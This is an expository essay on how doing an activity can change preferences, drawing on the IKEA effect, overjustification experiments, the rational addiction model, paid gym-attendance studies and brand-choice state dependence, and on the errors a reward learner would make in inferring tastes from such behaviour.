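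Another experiment compared amateur origami with the work of experts. People who had folded a frog or a crane bid $0.23 for it, while other people bid $0.05 for the same object and $0.27 for one made by an expert. The folders seem to have thought that others would value their work about as much as they did. In a separate group, 14 students bid $0.19 for their own cranes and guessed that the average student would bid $0.21.

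Two more experiments suggest that the added value depends on finishing the object and leaving it intact. Norton and colleagues gave 118 students small Lego sets and had them bid for their own set and for a partner's. Students who had built a set bid $0.84 for their own and $0.42 for the partner's. Students who had built a set and then taken it apart bid $0.43 and $0.29, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the other experiment, people who had finished a storage box bid $1.46 on average, while people told to stop two steps before the end bid $0.59.

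This makes it unlikely that the students had come to enjoy building. If they had, they should also have wanted the dismantled sets, which they could build again. The students who took their sets apart had also done the most work and handled the bricks longest. The students seem to have placed the extra value on the finished object, or on the satisfaction of having finished it, although the groups were small and the sums were tiny.

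The effect on prices has held up fairly well. *When labor leads to persuasion*, a doctoral thesis (Pelled, 2023), combined 45 studies in which people assembled or customised a product and then valued it, and found an average effect of 0.57. Small studies with weak results appeared to be missing, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.38. The effect was about the same in studies with customisation (0.58) and without it (0.56), which suggests that it isn't just due to people choosing features, such as a T-shirt's design, that suit them better.

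Pelled also found larger effects in studies where people felt more strongly that the product was theirs, and suggests that effort may matter mainly because it creates this sense of ownership. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017), by Marko Sarstedt and colleagues, supports the original effect and also identifies ownership as a mechanism. People often value things more just because they own them, so on this view anything else that made the box feel like theirs could replace the labour. Pelled's outcomes include prices, liking, pride, mood and how much of a self-made snack people ate, but not whether people wanted to build another product.

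### When payment lowers interest

Researchers who did watch whether people went back to an activity were mostly looking for the opposite effect. In 1971 the psychologist Edward Deci had 24 students solve puzzles made of plastic blocks in three sessions. In the middle of each session he left the room for eight minutes, and the students could keep solving puzzles, read magazines or do nothing. In the second session only, half of them earned $1 for each puzzle they solved.

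Deci paid one group of students during the second of three sessions. They spent an average of 248 seconds of the free period on the puzzles in the first session, 314 in the second and 199 in the third. The students he never paid spent 214, 206 and 242. The groups were small and the contrast between them was not significant at the usual threshold, but Deci's measure was more direct than a rating because the students could have stopped working on the puzzles at any time.

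Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found a clearer result in 1973 with nursery-school children who already liked drawing. They promised some children a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later they put the drawing materials out again with no certificates on offer. Children who had been promised a certificate spent about 9 per cent of their free time drawing, compared with about 17 per cent for those who had received nothing and 18 per cent for those who had received a surprise certificate. The certificate therefore reduced children's interest only when they had drawn in order to get it.

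Lepper and colleagues called this the overjustification effect. A child who draws for a certificate has an obvious outside reason for drawing, so she concludes that she must not like it so much. Bem's account of choice uses the same reasoning.

Researchers disputed for years how general the effect is. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do not usually reduce interest, except for tangible rewards that people expect and receive simply for doing the task. Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan replied in 1999 with an analysis of 128 experiments. They objected that Cameron and Pierce had mixed interesting tasks with dull ones, in which people have little interest to lose. For interesting tasks, they found that expected, tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on the activity by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations, depending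 on what the reward was for, while praise increased that time.

The two sides agree on more than the tone of the dispute suggests. Both found that promising people rewards merely for taking part in an enjoyable activity did harm, and neither found this for dull tasks. In a less noticed result, the 1999 analysis found that tangible rewards had a much smaller effect on how interesting people said the activity was (−0.07) than on whether they went back to it (−0.34). Conclusions about the effect of rewards would therefore depend on whether researchers asked people or watched them.

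| Experiment | What people did | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Festinger and Carlsmith | Praised a dull task for $1 or $20 | Stated enjoyment of the task |
| Vaidis and colleagues | Argued for a policy they opposed | Agreement with the policy |
| Aronson and Mills | Passed an embarrassing test to join a group | Liking for the group |
| Norton and colleagues | Assembled a product | Price offered for the product, and liking for it |
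| Deci; Lepper and colleagues | Did something enjoyable, with or without a reward | Time spent on it later, with no reward on offer |

If doing an activity raises the reward of doing it, people should go back to it more when no other reward is offered. Only the experiments in the last row checked this, and they found that people went back less after being paid. Deci's unpaid students spent 28 seconds longer on the puzzles in the third session than in the first, but there were only twelve of them, and they may have lasted longer because they had become better at the puzzles. However, some experiments that paid people to start an activity left them with a lasting habit.

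### What a reward learner would infer from the payments

A learner that sees only the middle session of Deci's experiment, and does not know about the money, infers that the paid students like puzzles much more than the others, because they spent 314 seconds on them and the others spent 206. If it sees only the last session, it infers the reverse, because the students who had been paid spent 199 seconds and the others spent 242. In the first session, before any payment, the two groups were fairly close, with the students who would later be paid slightly ahead.

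Telling the learner about the money helps, but it still has to decide which unpaid sessions to compare with the paid ones. In an invented example, Ana plays the cello on 50 evenings in 100 and reads on the others. A relative then pays her to play, and she plays on 73. After the payments stop, she plays on 38. Under the softmax rule with β at 1, the difference in reward between the cello and the book is 0 at first, 1 while she is paid and −0.5 afterwards. A learner that assumes fixed tastes might write this difference as

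difference = a + w × pay

where pay is 1 on paid evenings and 0 on the others, a is how much more she values playing than reading, and w is what the money adds. If its data cover the first two periods, it finds that a is 0 and w is 1. If they cover the last two, it finds that a is −0.5 and w is 1.5.

Each answer fits its own data exactly. The learner with the later data concludes that Ana always preferred reading and cares 1.5 times as much about money as she really does. It treats the damage the payments did as part of her original taste, and it would recommend paying her more if somebody wanted her to play.

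A learner errs in the opposite direction if an action raises the stated value. In the 1959 experiment, a learner that took the students' praise at face value would conclude that both paid groups enjoyed the pegs. A more careful learner would discount the praise that cost $20 and believe the praise that cost $1, and the students' own ratings would seem to support it. But the control group's −0.45 suggests that the students did not enjoy the tasks before they praised them. The rule that free statements reveal more than forced ones also does badly in the replication, where students who felt free to refuse were no more favourable to higher fees than students who were told to write.

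A learner could make a different mistake with the assembled boxes. If it sees a student bid extra for a box she built, it may infer that she likes assembling boxes and offer her another flat pack. The results from the students who took their Lego apart give little reason to think she would want one.

In Ana's case, the learner needs data from the evenings she played before the payments began. It also needs data from similar players who were never paid, because her interest might have faded over the same period even without payment.

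## Habits that build up: the rational addiction model and experiments that paid people to start

Economists paid students to visit a gym for a month and found that many who had rarely gone before kept going after the money stopped. In contrast, Deci's paid puzzle solvers and the children who drew for a certificate spent less time on the activity once the reward ended. An economic model from 1988, in which a larger habit stock makes the next act more rewarding, is one possible explanation for how a short period of payment could have a lasting effect.

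### How the stock works

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, applied the model to alcohol and cocaine, but also to work, music, television and religion. A person's utility at any moment is u(y, c, S), where c is how much of the habit-forming good they consume, y is everything else, and S is the stock of past consumption. The stock changes at the rate

c − δS

so consumption adds to it while a fraction δ fades away in each unit of time. "Rational" means that the person follows a consistent plan that gives the highest total utility over their life, knowing how today's consumption will change the stock. The person need not care much about the future. Someone who ignores it entirely still fits the definition, although Becker and Murphy ask whether such a person deserves the name.

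In a simple version of the model, Ana gets a reward of −2 + k from each cello session, where k is her habit stock. The stock starts at 0, and each session changes it from k to 0.8k + 1. An evening without the cello gives her a reward of 0, and the stock shrinks to 0.8k.

| Session | Stock before it | Reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | −0.2 | −3.2 |
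| 4 | 2.44 | +0.44 | −2.76 |
| 5 | 2.95 | +0.95 | −1.81 |
| 6 | 3.36 | +1.36 | −0.45 |
| 7 | 3.69 | +1.69 | +1.24 |

The stock approaches 5, where each session adds as much as fades, so the reward rises towards +3. The total reward so far first becomes positive at the seventh session. A short-sighted Ana compares −2 with 0 on the first evening and stays on the sofa. She faces the same choice every evening after that, so she never starts. A far-sighted Ana starts if she has at least seven sessions ahead of her, or at least twelve if the alternative is a book worth 1 to her.

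Most people are somewhere between these extremes. Suppose Ana can play for as long as she likes but gives each session less weight than the one before it. She starts if each session counts for at least 77 per cent as much as the previous one.

### When a stock produces a habit

A forward-looking person considers how each act affects their future, so a stock that makes consuming more enjoyable does not always lead them to consume more. Becker and Murphy add this future effect to the market price and call the result the full price. A cello session has a low full price because it makes later sessions better. As the stock grows, however, each addition usually brings less benefit, so the full price rises. The full price of a harmful good also rises, because each addition does more damage than the last.

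A habit forms when enjoyment rises faster than the full price. Near a steady level of consumption, this happens if

(σ + 2δ) × α_cS > −α_SS

Here σ is how heavily the person discounts the future, and δ is again how fast the stock fades. The term α_cS is how much a larger stock raises the value of consuming a little more. The term α_SS, which is usually negative, is how quickly the stock's own effect on the person worsens or levels off as the stock grows. Economists call the condition adjacent complementarity because consumption at one time encourages consumption soon afterwards.

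If σ is 0.1, δ is 0.2 and α_cS is 1, the left side is 0.5. Past consumption then raises present consumption if −α_SS is 0.4 but lowers it if −α_SS is 0.6, even though the stock still makes each extra unit more enjoyable. For a more impatient person, with a σ of 0.3, the left side is 0.7, so they would form a habit in either case. In Ana's example, the stock affects her only through the reward of playing, so −α_SS is zero and the condition always holds.

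Impatience therefore makes people more prone to habits in general, but it also affects which habits they form. An impatient person gives little weight to the future harm from heroin or the future benefit from practice. Becker and Murphy conclude that drug addicts tend to focus on the present, while joggers and religious people tend to focus on the future.

### The threshold between abstaining and heavy use

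If Ana is short-sighted and her stock is exactly 2, she doesn't care whether she plays, because the reward is 0. Playing raises her stock to 2.6, which makes the next session worth playing, while skipping lowers it to 1.6, where the next session isn't worth it. If she starts above 2, she ends up playing every evening, and if she starts below 2, she gives up.

Someone who wants Ana to play could therefore pay her to start. After two paid sessions her stock is 1.8, and she stops when the payments end. After three it is 2.44, and she continues without pay. Patience lowers the threshold. If Ana weights each future session 70 per cent as much as the one before, she still won't start from zero without pay, but she will continue once her stock passes 0.6, so one paid session is enough.

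Becker and Murphy call such a point an unstable steady state. It can exist even for people who anticipate all the consequences. People just below the threshold drift towards abstaining and people just above it drift towards heavy use, which explains why few people consume small, constant amounts of strongly addictive goods, such as cigarettes and cocaine. Alcohol consumption varies more smoothly, presumably because alcohol is not addictive for many people.

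A temporary shock can also push someone permanently over the threshold. Becker and Murphy describe a soldier who starts taking heroin under the stress of fighting in Vietnam. If he builds up enough stock there, he remains addicted after he returns home, although he would eventually have abstained if he had never gone. Most addicted veterans did stop after their return, but many did not. Similarly, two people with identical reward functions could develop different habits if only one of them had been paid to take three cello lessons. A learner that saw only their later evenings would infer that their tastes had always differed. It is just as hard to tell a habit from a lasting difference between people using purchase records.

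### When the stock does harm

In the harmful case, a larger stock raises the value of consuming again but lowers the person's well-being. Addiction researchers call these effects reinforcement and tolerance.

In another invented example, someone considers smoking one cigarette each evening. The stock, k, follows the same rule as Ana's. An evening is worth −k without a cigarette and 1 − 0.5k with one, so smoking always improves the evening, by 1 + 0.5k, and the improvement grows with the habit. But the evenings get worse. The first is worth 1, the second 0.5 and the fourth −0.22, and the running total turns negative on the seventh. As the stock approaches 5, the value of an evening approaches −1.5 with a cigarette and −5 without one, compared with 0 for a person who never started.

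A short-sighted person starts, because 1 is better than 0, but a far-sighted person with many evenings ahead does not. For someone who quits from a stock of 5, the evenings without cigarettes are worth −5, −4, −3.2 and so on, and their total does not exceed that of continued smoking until the seventeenth evening. A smoker who looks two weeks ahead will therefore carry on, and one who looks a month ahead will quit.

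Becker and Murphy argue that strong addictions end abruptly because present and future consumption reinforce each other. A person who plans to consume little later therefore has reason to consume little now, so cutting down gradually makes no sense. They think this explains quitting "cold turkey" without a theory of weak will. They compare a smoker who says he wants to stop but can't to a single person who says he wants to marry but can't. Both will act once the long-term benefits sufficiently outweigh the difficulty of changing.

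Critics of earlier work in this tradition objected that it implied happy addicts, while real ones are often miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because a death, a divorce or some other event made them unhappy, and that they would be even unhappier if somebody stopped them from consuming. In the cigarette example, taking away the cigarettes makes the smoker worse off for sixteen evenings and better off after that. He is worse off overall only if one accepts the low weight he gives to the later evenings. That assumption matters for policy because, as *Is Addiction "Rational"?* explains, the model implies that governments should regulate addictive goods only for the harm that users do to others.

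### Has Ana's taste changed?

Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes stay fixed applies here too. Ana's reward function is −2 + k on both the first evening and the hundredth. Her reward changes because k does, just as her enjoyment of a meal changes with how hungry she is.

One objection is that people normally call this a change of taste. Gene Callahan (2001), in an article that borrows Stigler and Becker's title, points out that someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year would say that their tastes had changed. In Ana's case, we can say that her reward for playing rose from −2 to nearly 3, or that a fixed function received a larger input, and both descriptions predict the same behaviour. Stigler and Becker nearly concede this for music, noting that their analysis could also be stated by saying that exposure raises the marginal utility of time spent on music.

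Stigler and Becker preferred to assume fixed tastes because changes in prices, incomes and stocks have predictable effects, while a change in taste can explain anything. But fixed tastes do not predict much by themselves either, and the predictions depend mostly on what is assumed about the stocks. Stigler and Becker assumed that heroin use depletes a stock of "euphoric capital", so users need more heroin for the same euphoria, and concluded that a higher price would have a relatively small effect on addicts' use. Eleven years later, Becker and Murphy kept the fixed tastes but assumed that use builds up a stock that raises the value of using again. They concluded that demand for addictive goods responds more to price in the long run than demand for other goods does. Their model can also produce cycles of overeating and dieting if it has one stock for weight and another for the desire to eat.

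Becker and Murphy also abandoned part of Stigler and Becker's original claim. Stigler and Becker held that consistently stable preferences imply no discounting of the future, and that differences in taste between people had not helped to explain any significant behaviour. In Becker and Murphy's 1988 model, differences in how heavily people discount the future help to explain who becomes addicted.

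Becker and Murphy respond to the objection that their approach differs from theories of changing preferences only in language. They say the rival theories often describe a person with two personalities, one of which joins Alcoholics Anonymous to restrain the other. In their own model, a person has one plan, and someone who expects to consume more later consumes more now. This difference is real and testable, but it concerns whether people foresee their habits and act consistently, not whether their tastes change. If Ana's taste changed and she knew that it would, she would behave exactly as she does in Becker and Murphy's model.

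However we describe the stock k, a reward learner that takes it as an input can predict that Ana will enjoy the cello after ten lessons and dislike it after a long break. As with Carroll and colleagues' cognitive states, this doesn't settle whose evaluation should count, because the running total includes later rewards at full weight, while Ana on the first evening might give them less.

### Paying students to go to the gym

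An experimenter can test for a habit stock by inducing some people to do an activity for a while, then removing the inducement and seeing whether they continue. Charness and Gneezy (2009), in *Incentives to Exercise*, did this with two groups of university students, paying some of them to go to the gym. They measured attendance from the cards students swiped to enter, rather than from self-reports. They expected the payments either to destroy the students' own motivation, as in Deci's experiment, or to build a habit, as in Becker and Murphy's model.

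In the first experiment, 120 students at the University of Chicago received a leaflet about the benefits of exercise. The researchers offered 80 of them $25 to visit the gym once in the following week, then offered half of those students another $100 to go at least eight more times in the next four weeks. The second experiment, at the University of California, San Diego, was similar, but everyone received $175 for attending three sessions of body measurements. The groups differed only in whether they also had to visit the gym once, eight times or not at all, so differences in payment could not explain differences in exercise. The table shows average visits per week.

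| Experiment | Requirement | Before | After payments ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | None | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| | One visit | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| | One visit, then eight more | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| San Diego | None | 0.81 | 1.10 |
| | One visit | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| | Eight visits | 0.52 | 1.46 |

In the eight-visit group, attendance roughly doubled in Chicago and nearly tripled in San Diego. Attendance in the other San Diego groups also rose, by about 0.3 visits a week, so the required visits account for only part of the eight-visit group's increase there.

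All of the increase came from students who had been going less than once a week. In Chicago, their average rose from 0.10 to 1.09 visits a week, and 12 of the 27 became regular visitors. In San Diego, it rose from 0.20 to 1.41, and 26 of the 49 became regulars. The eleven San Diego students in the eight-visit group who were already regulars went slightly less afterwards, while regulars in the other groups went slightly more. The difference was only marginally significant, but it was in the same direction as Deci's result. A drop like this could not show up in students who had never gone.

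A single required visit had little effect. Charness and Gneezy take this as evidence that the students needed more than to get over the trouble of finding the gym and learning how it works. The result fits a threshold, since the short-sighted Ana also stops if she has too few paid sessions. It is also consistent with learning, since one visit may be too few to find out whether you enjoy exercise.

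The San Diego measurements also help show whether the students went to the gym instead of exercising elsewhere. Over the twenty weeks between the first and last measurements, students in the eight-visit group lost an average of 0.34 kilograms, while those with no requirement gained 0.57. Body fat fell by 0.78 percentage points in the eight-visit group and rose by 1.41 in the comparison group. Charness and Gneezy acknowledge that their measure of body fat was noisy and that part of the difference arose because the comparison group got worse.

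### Does the habit last?

Charness and Gneezy followed students after the payments ended, for seven weeks in Chicago and thirteen in San Diego, and found no significant decline in attendance in either. In San Diego, the eight-visit group's weekly attendance fell by 0.01 visits each week, a rate at which the gain would take 120 weeks to disappear. But a trend measured over thirteen weeks is weak evidence about the next hundred, and both experiments ended with the school year, before the long summer break.

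A break is a strong test of a habit stock, because the stock should fade while people stay away. After eight sessions, Ana's stock is 4.16. If she then misses eight, it falls to 0.70 and the next session is worth −1.30 to her, so a short-sighted Ana will not go back.

Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, followed people through such a break. They repeated the Chicago experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, with students and staff who said they did not regularly go to a gym. Everyone received $25 for one visit, and a randomly chosen half could then earn $100 by going twice a week for four weeks. The final sample had 54 people in the paid group and 57 in the comparison group. Acland and Levy reported that the paid group made 0.188 more visits a week than the comparison group in the eight weeks after the payments ended. After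 the four-week winter break, they could no longer detect a difference.

Acland and Levy interpreted this as a habit that had formed and then decayed. But März (2019), in *Comment on "Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance"*, showed that they had misreported some of their estimates, and that the correct estimates do not confirm a habit. Even the original result was close to the usual threshold for significance, with a standard error of 0.095 and a 95 per cent interval from almost zero to about 0.37 visits a week.

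März concludes that there was no habit effect, which is somewhat stronger than his correction supports, because an experiment with 111 people could easily miss a small effect. Acland and Levy calculate that the corresponding effect in the Chicago experiment was 0.64 visits a week, and the Berkeley data make an effect of that size unlikely among the participants there. Later experiments that paid people to exercise have generally found modest effects, and some have found none. The evidence from gyms therefore suggests that paying people to start can leave a habit in some groups for a few months, but it does not establish that the habit survives an interruption.

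It also does not show what changed in the students who kept going. Acland and Levy point out that Becker and Murphy's definition covers any case in which past consumption raises the value of present consumption, whatever the cause. Students may have found exercise more pleasant than they had expected, or made friends at the gym. As with Ana's lessons, we cannot tell these explanations apart from an attendance record without a long break, and Charness and Gneezy did not ask students whether they had come to enjoy exercise.

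### Do people foresee their own habits?

Becker and Murphy's "rational" person knows in advance how the stock will grow. Acland and Levy tested this by asking people to predict their gym attendance, before and after the month of payments. Participants valued certificates that would pay a fixed sum, from $1 to $7, for each day they went to the gym in a certain week. Someone who valued a $5 certificate at $15 presumably expected to go about three times. Acland and Levy also asked directly how often people would go if they held the certificate.

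Before the month of payments, people predicted 2.5 to 5.5 times as many visits as they made, and afterwards they still predicted two to four times as many. Both groups lowered their predictions over the month, but the paid group lowered theirs by 0.421 fewer visits a week. Acland and Levy inferred that the paid group had not foreseen the habit and revised their predictions once they had it. They attributed this failure to projection bias, the tendency to assume that one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones.

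If the payments produced no habit, people were right not to predict one, as März argues. People's general overestimate of how often they will go to the gym does not depend on the disputed result. It conflicts with Becker and Murphy's model, in which a person follows a consistent plan, because people who expect to go three times and go once are not carrying out their plan.

Becker and Murphy's evidence of foresight came mainly from smoking. They cite an estimate that new information about its dangers had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34 per cent eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, although the diseases it causes were decades away for them. This is good evidence that many people care about distant harm, but weaker evidence that they foresee their own addiction, since someone can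 fear lung cancer without considering how hard it will be to stop smoking.

The more specific test uses future prices. Suppose Ana's teacher announces that the fee will rise from the fifth lesson onwards by an amount worth 4 to her. No session is worth more than 3, so she will stop after the fourth. The first four sessions together are worth −2.76, so a far-sighted Ana will not start, even though tonight's lesson is unchanged. A short-sighted Ana who already plays will continue until the fee rises. Becker and Murphy therefore proposed that checking whether people consume less of an addictive good when they expect higher prices would be a major way to distinguish rational addiction from short-sighted habit.

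Economists tested the rational addiction model on cigarettes and found support for it. In *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, Chaloupka (1990) estimated demand separately by age and education. He found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more short-sightedly than older and more educated ones, and that the more addicted, short-sighted smokers responded more to price in the long run.

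But ordinary sales figures can show the same pattern without any addiction. Suppose milk sales fall steadily because the population is ageing, from 100 litres per person to 98, 96, 94 and 92. The milk people drank in the past doesn't affect how much they want now, and nobody plans ahead. Yet each year's figure is exactly halfway between the figures for the year before and the year after, so an economist who tries to explain this year's consumption by last year's and next year's will find that both matter, as the rational addiction model predicts. In the simplest version of the model, the weight on next year relative to last year also measures patience. Here the weights are equal, so the economist would wrongly conclude that milk is addictive and that the people who drink it care about next year as much as this one.

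The same problem arises with prices, because next year's price resembles this year's and both may follow changes in demand. A test of this kind is convincing only if it finds no effect for goods that are not addictive, and if the future price changed for reasons unrelated to demand.

*Is Addiction "Rational"?* shows that the earlier results in favour of the model were very fragile, and proposes a better test using increases in US state cigarette taxes. After a legislature passes an increase, smokers can know about the higher price before they have to pay it. Monthly data gave strong evidence that consumption fell during this period, so at least some smokers look ahead. This does not imply that they will keep to a consistent plan. A smoker who expects to give in to temptation later may also cut down when he hears about a tax, because the tax will help him resist.

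A reward learner faces the same ambiguity with Ana. If it sees her play on the first evening, it may conclude that she already values playing more than reading, when she may be accepting a reward of −2 for the sake of later ones. Observing more evenings does not help much, because she plays on all of them in either case. Seeing whether she starts when she knows there will be only five lessons would help more. She will take them if she already likes playing, but decline if she is building up a habit, because the five together are then worth −1.81 to her.

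## Repeat purchases: telling a growing taste from a fixed one

A shopper who has bought the same brand of margarine ten weeks running will probably buy it again. She may have liked it best all along, or she may buy it now because she bought it before. In the second case, if the shop had run out of it in the first week, she would be just as loyal to another brand today. Economists call the first explanation heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences between people, and the second state dependence, meaning an effect of past behaviour on later behaviour.

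Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, drew the distinction in a study of married women's employment. He calls state dependence true when an event changes the preferences, prices or constraints behind later choices, so that an otherwise identical person who missed the event would behave differently. He calls it spurious when the event changes nothing, and past behaviour predicts later behaviour only because both reflect traits that the observer did not measure. He pictures each person drawing balls from an urn and acting when the ball is red. Under heterogeneity, people's urns hold different mixes of colours that never change. Under state dependence, everyone starts with the same mix, and drawing a red ball adds more red balls to the urn.

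True state dependence covers more than a change in preferences. A woman who has worked can earn more and has already paid the costs of starting work, so she may be more likely to work next year even if she likes working no better. Heckman mentions a stronger preference for work as one of several possible sources.

The distinction matters for policy. Heckman describes a dispute over short-term measures to reduce unemployment. Phelps held that they have lasting benefits because people who keep their jobs keep gaining experience. Cripps and Tarling assumed that being unemployed has no effect on a person's later chances, which implies that the measures have no long-run benefit.

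### Two populations with the same record

Suppose we record whether each person buys a certain brand each week. In population A, half the people buy it with probability 0.9 every week and the other half with probability 0.1, whatever they did before. In population B, everyone buys it with probability 0.5 in the first week. After that, they buy it with probability 0.82 if they bought it the week before and 0.18 if they did not.

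| First two weeks | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41 | 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41 |
| Yes, no | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 |
| No, yes | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 |
| No, no | 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41 | 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41 |

Every row matches, so two weeks of data cannot distinguish the populations, however many people we record. In both, people who bought in the first week are 64 percentage points more likely to buy in the second than people who did not. The first purchase causes that whole gap in population B and none of it in population A.

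A third week of purchases distinguishes the two populations. Among people who didn't buy in the first week but did in the second, population A has equal numbers of frequent and infrequent buyers, since 0.1 × 0.9 equals 0.9 × 0.1. They therefore buy at a rate of 0.5 in the third week. In population B, the rate is 0.82 because these people bought the week before.

| Record so far | Third-week rate in A | Third-week rate in B |
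|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| No, yes | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Yes, no | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| No, no | 0.11 | 0.18 |

In population A, only the number of past purchases is informative, because it indicates which type of person we are probably looking at. In population B, only the latest week matters.

This test relies on strong assumptions. In A, each person's probability must stay the same from week to week, and one week's luck must not carry over into the next. In B, people must be identical, with no memory beyond one week. If people differ and purchases also have an effect, the "no, yes" rate could fall anywhere between 0.5 and 0.82, and we would need more weeks to work out how much each contributes. Heckman suggests estimating, from a long record of one person,

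chance of acting now = a + b × (number of past times they acted)

where a is that person's own starting tendency and b is the state dependence. If an analyst pools many people and gives them all the same a, the differences between them end up in b. In population A this would produce a b of 0.64 from the first two weeks, although the true value is zero.

Even a very long record cannot show whether buying changes people's tendencies if those tendencies drift by themselves. In population C, an invented variation, half the shoppers start the first week with a reason to buy the brand, such as a child at home who eats nothing else. Shoppers with the reason always buy, and the others never do. Each week, each shopper gains or loses the reason with probability 0.18, whether or not they bought the brand. People who bought last week therefore buy with probability 0.82, and the others with probability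 0.18, as in population B. Any given sequence of purchases is equally common in both populations, however many weeks are recorded, yet buying has no effect on anyone in population C.

Population C is a simple case of Heckman's fourth urn scheme, in which somebody replaces some balls at random after each draw, whatever the colour drawn. He found this kind of drift in his data, where unmeasured differences between women faded over time. After allowing for it, he still found that past employment had an important effect on current employment for women past their childbearing years, but only a weak effect for younger married women. Methods that mishandled the unmeasured differences greatly overstated the effect.

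An experimenter can distinguish population B from the other two by choosing people at random and making them buy the brand once. The following week, the share who buy it is 0.82 in population B. It is 0.5 in population A, because a random group contains equal numbers of frequent and infrequent buyers, and 0.5 in population C, because the purchase does not affect whether a shopper has a reason to buy. The test requires no assumption about how people's tendencies vary or drift. It does assume that a forced purchase affects people the same way as a chosen one, and the experiments on payment and on choice suggest that this isn't always so.

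### What purchase records show

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, used household purchase records to study why shoppers stay with a brand. They compared three explanations: loyalty, in which buying a brand raises its value to the shopper; search, in which she doesn't look at other brands because looking takes effort; and learning, in which she is still finding out how good the brands are and stays with one she knows. These explanations can lead to different later purchases. If shoppers were learning, for example, the influence of the last purchase should weaken once they had tried every brand. The data were consistent with loyalty, the explanation closest to an action-induced preference change, but not with search or learning.

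Estimates from such records depend on a guess about which brand each shopper was already attached to, because a panel usually begins when the shoppers have been buying for years. In *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, Simonov, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2019) tested common simple ways of making that guess, using simulations and real shopping panels. They found that these shortcuts could bias the estimate of state dependence by a factor of as much as 2 to 2.5, even in fairly long panels.

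An experiment would avoid the guess, and Levine and Seiler say the ideal one would randomly assign a group of customers to switch brands. They point out that if state dependence is strong, a firm can win customers with a temporary discount and keep them after raising the price. If tastes are fixed, customers go back to their usual brand once the discount ends.

In *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, Levine and Seiler use hurricanes in place of the experiment. People buy much more bottled water before a hurricane, shops run out, and households take home brands they would not normally buy. After the hurricane, purchases returned immediately to their earlier path, and Levine and Seiler could not reject the hypothesis of no state dependence. The usual method, which relies on price changes to explain why people switch brands, gave a positive estimate for the same product.

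This casts some doubt on estimates that rely on price changes, including those for other products. But not finding an effect doesn't prove there is none, and bottled water may be unusual because shoppers have little to get used to in any one brand. The hurricane also changed only a few purchases. Similarly, Charness and Gneezy found that requiring a single gym visit had little effect, but requiring eight more did have one.

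### People who moved to another state

Moving house changes where people shop but not what they have bought in the past. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2010), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, used this to look for effects of past purchases that build up over decades. They combined two years of scanned purchases by 38,098 American households, in 238 categories of packaged goods, with a survey of where people had lived. In each category they took the two best-selling brands and measured how often a household chose the leader. The leader's share averaged 63 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across states.

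Suppose the leading brand takes 50 per cent of purchases among lifelong residents of one state and 70 per cent in another. If buying depended only on current prices, availability and advertising, someone who moved from the first state to the second would buy it 70 per cent of the time. If it depended only on tastes formed in childhood, they would still buy it 50 per cent of the time. Bronnenberg and colleagues found that about 60 per cent of the gap closes at once, so the newcomer would buy it 62 per cent of the time. Half of the remaining gap takes more than 20 years to close, and after 50 years newcomers still differ detectably from lifelong residents. People who moved after the age of 25 also converged, so their tastes were not settled in childhood.

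However, people who move may already have tastes halfway between the two states, in which case heterogeneity could explain the result. In one of two checks, the researchers followed 115 people who moved during the period of the purchase records. Before moving, these people had closed only 9 per cent of the gap, with a 95 per cent interval of about −3 to 21 per cent. This rules out a large difference before the move but not a moderate one.

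They also looked at 52 pairs of brands in which both brands first appeared in 1955 or later. People who moved before either brand was on sale bought them in the same proportions as lifelong residents of their new state. If migrants had brought a fixed taste with them, it should have affected these purchases too. People who moved after at least one brand was on sale showed the usual slow convergence. This is the more convincing check because it compares people with similar histories of moving who differ in whether they could have bought either brand in their old state.

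The analysis also assumes that a brand's share in a state was, on average, the same in the past as it is now. The researchers checked this for 27 categories by comparing current shares with newspaper surveys from 1948 to 1968. Individual shares had changed a good deal, but on average the old and new shares were close enough to be consistent with the assumption.

Bronnenberg and colleagues summarise these patterns with a version of the habit-stock model in which shoppers do not look ahead:

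chance of choosing the leading brand = 0.62 × current conditions + 0.38 × stock

The stock is a weighted average of the shopper's past choices between the two brands, and each year's choices lose 2.6 per cent of their weight per year. By this formula, the most recent year makes up about 4 per cent of a forty-year-old's stock. If she had bought only the other brand during that year instead of only the leader, her chance of buying the leader now would be about 1.5 percentage points lower (0.38 × 0.04). Buying a few bottles of unfamiliar water before a hurricane would have an effect far too small to notice, so the migration and hurricane results are compatible. Strong loyalty from one purchase to the next is harder to explain this way, because a stock that changes this slowly would produce almost none.

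The migration data do not show what the stock consists of. Bronnenberg and colleagues use "brand preferences" as shorthand for willingness to pay, which includes beliefs about quality, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully separate habit from learning, past advertising or seeing what neighbours buy. The stock mattered more in heavily advertised categories and in those where other people can see what you use. They also found substantial persistence in the remaining categories, and think some habit formation is probably needed to explain it.

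### Why behaviour does not fix the reward

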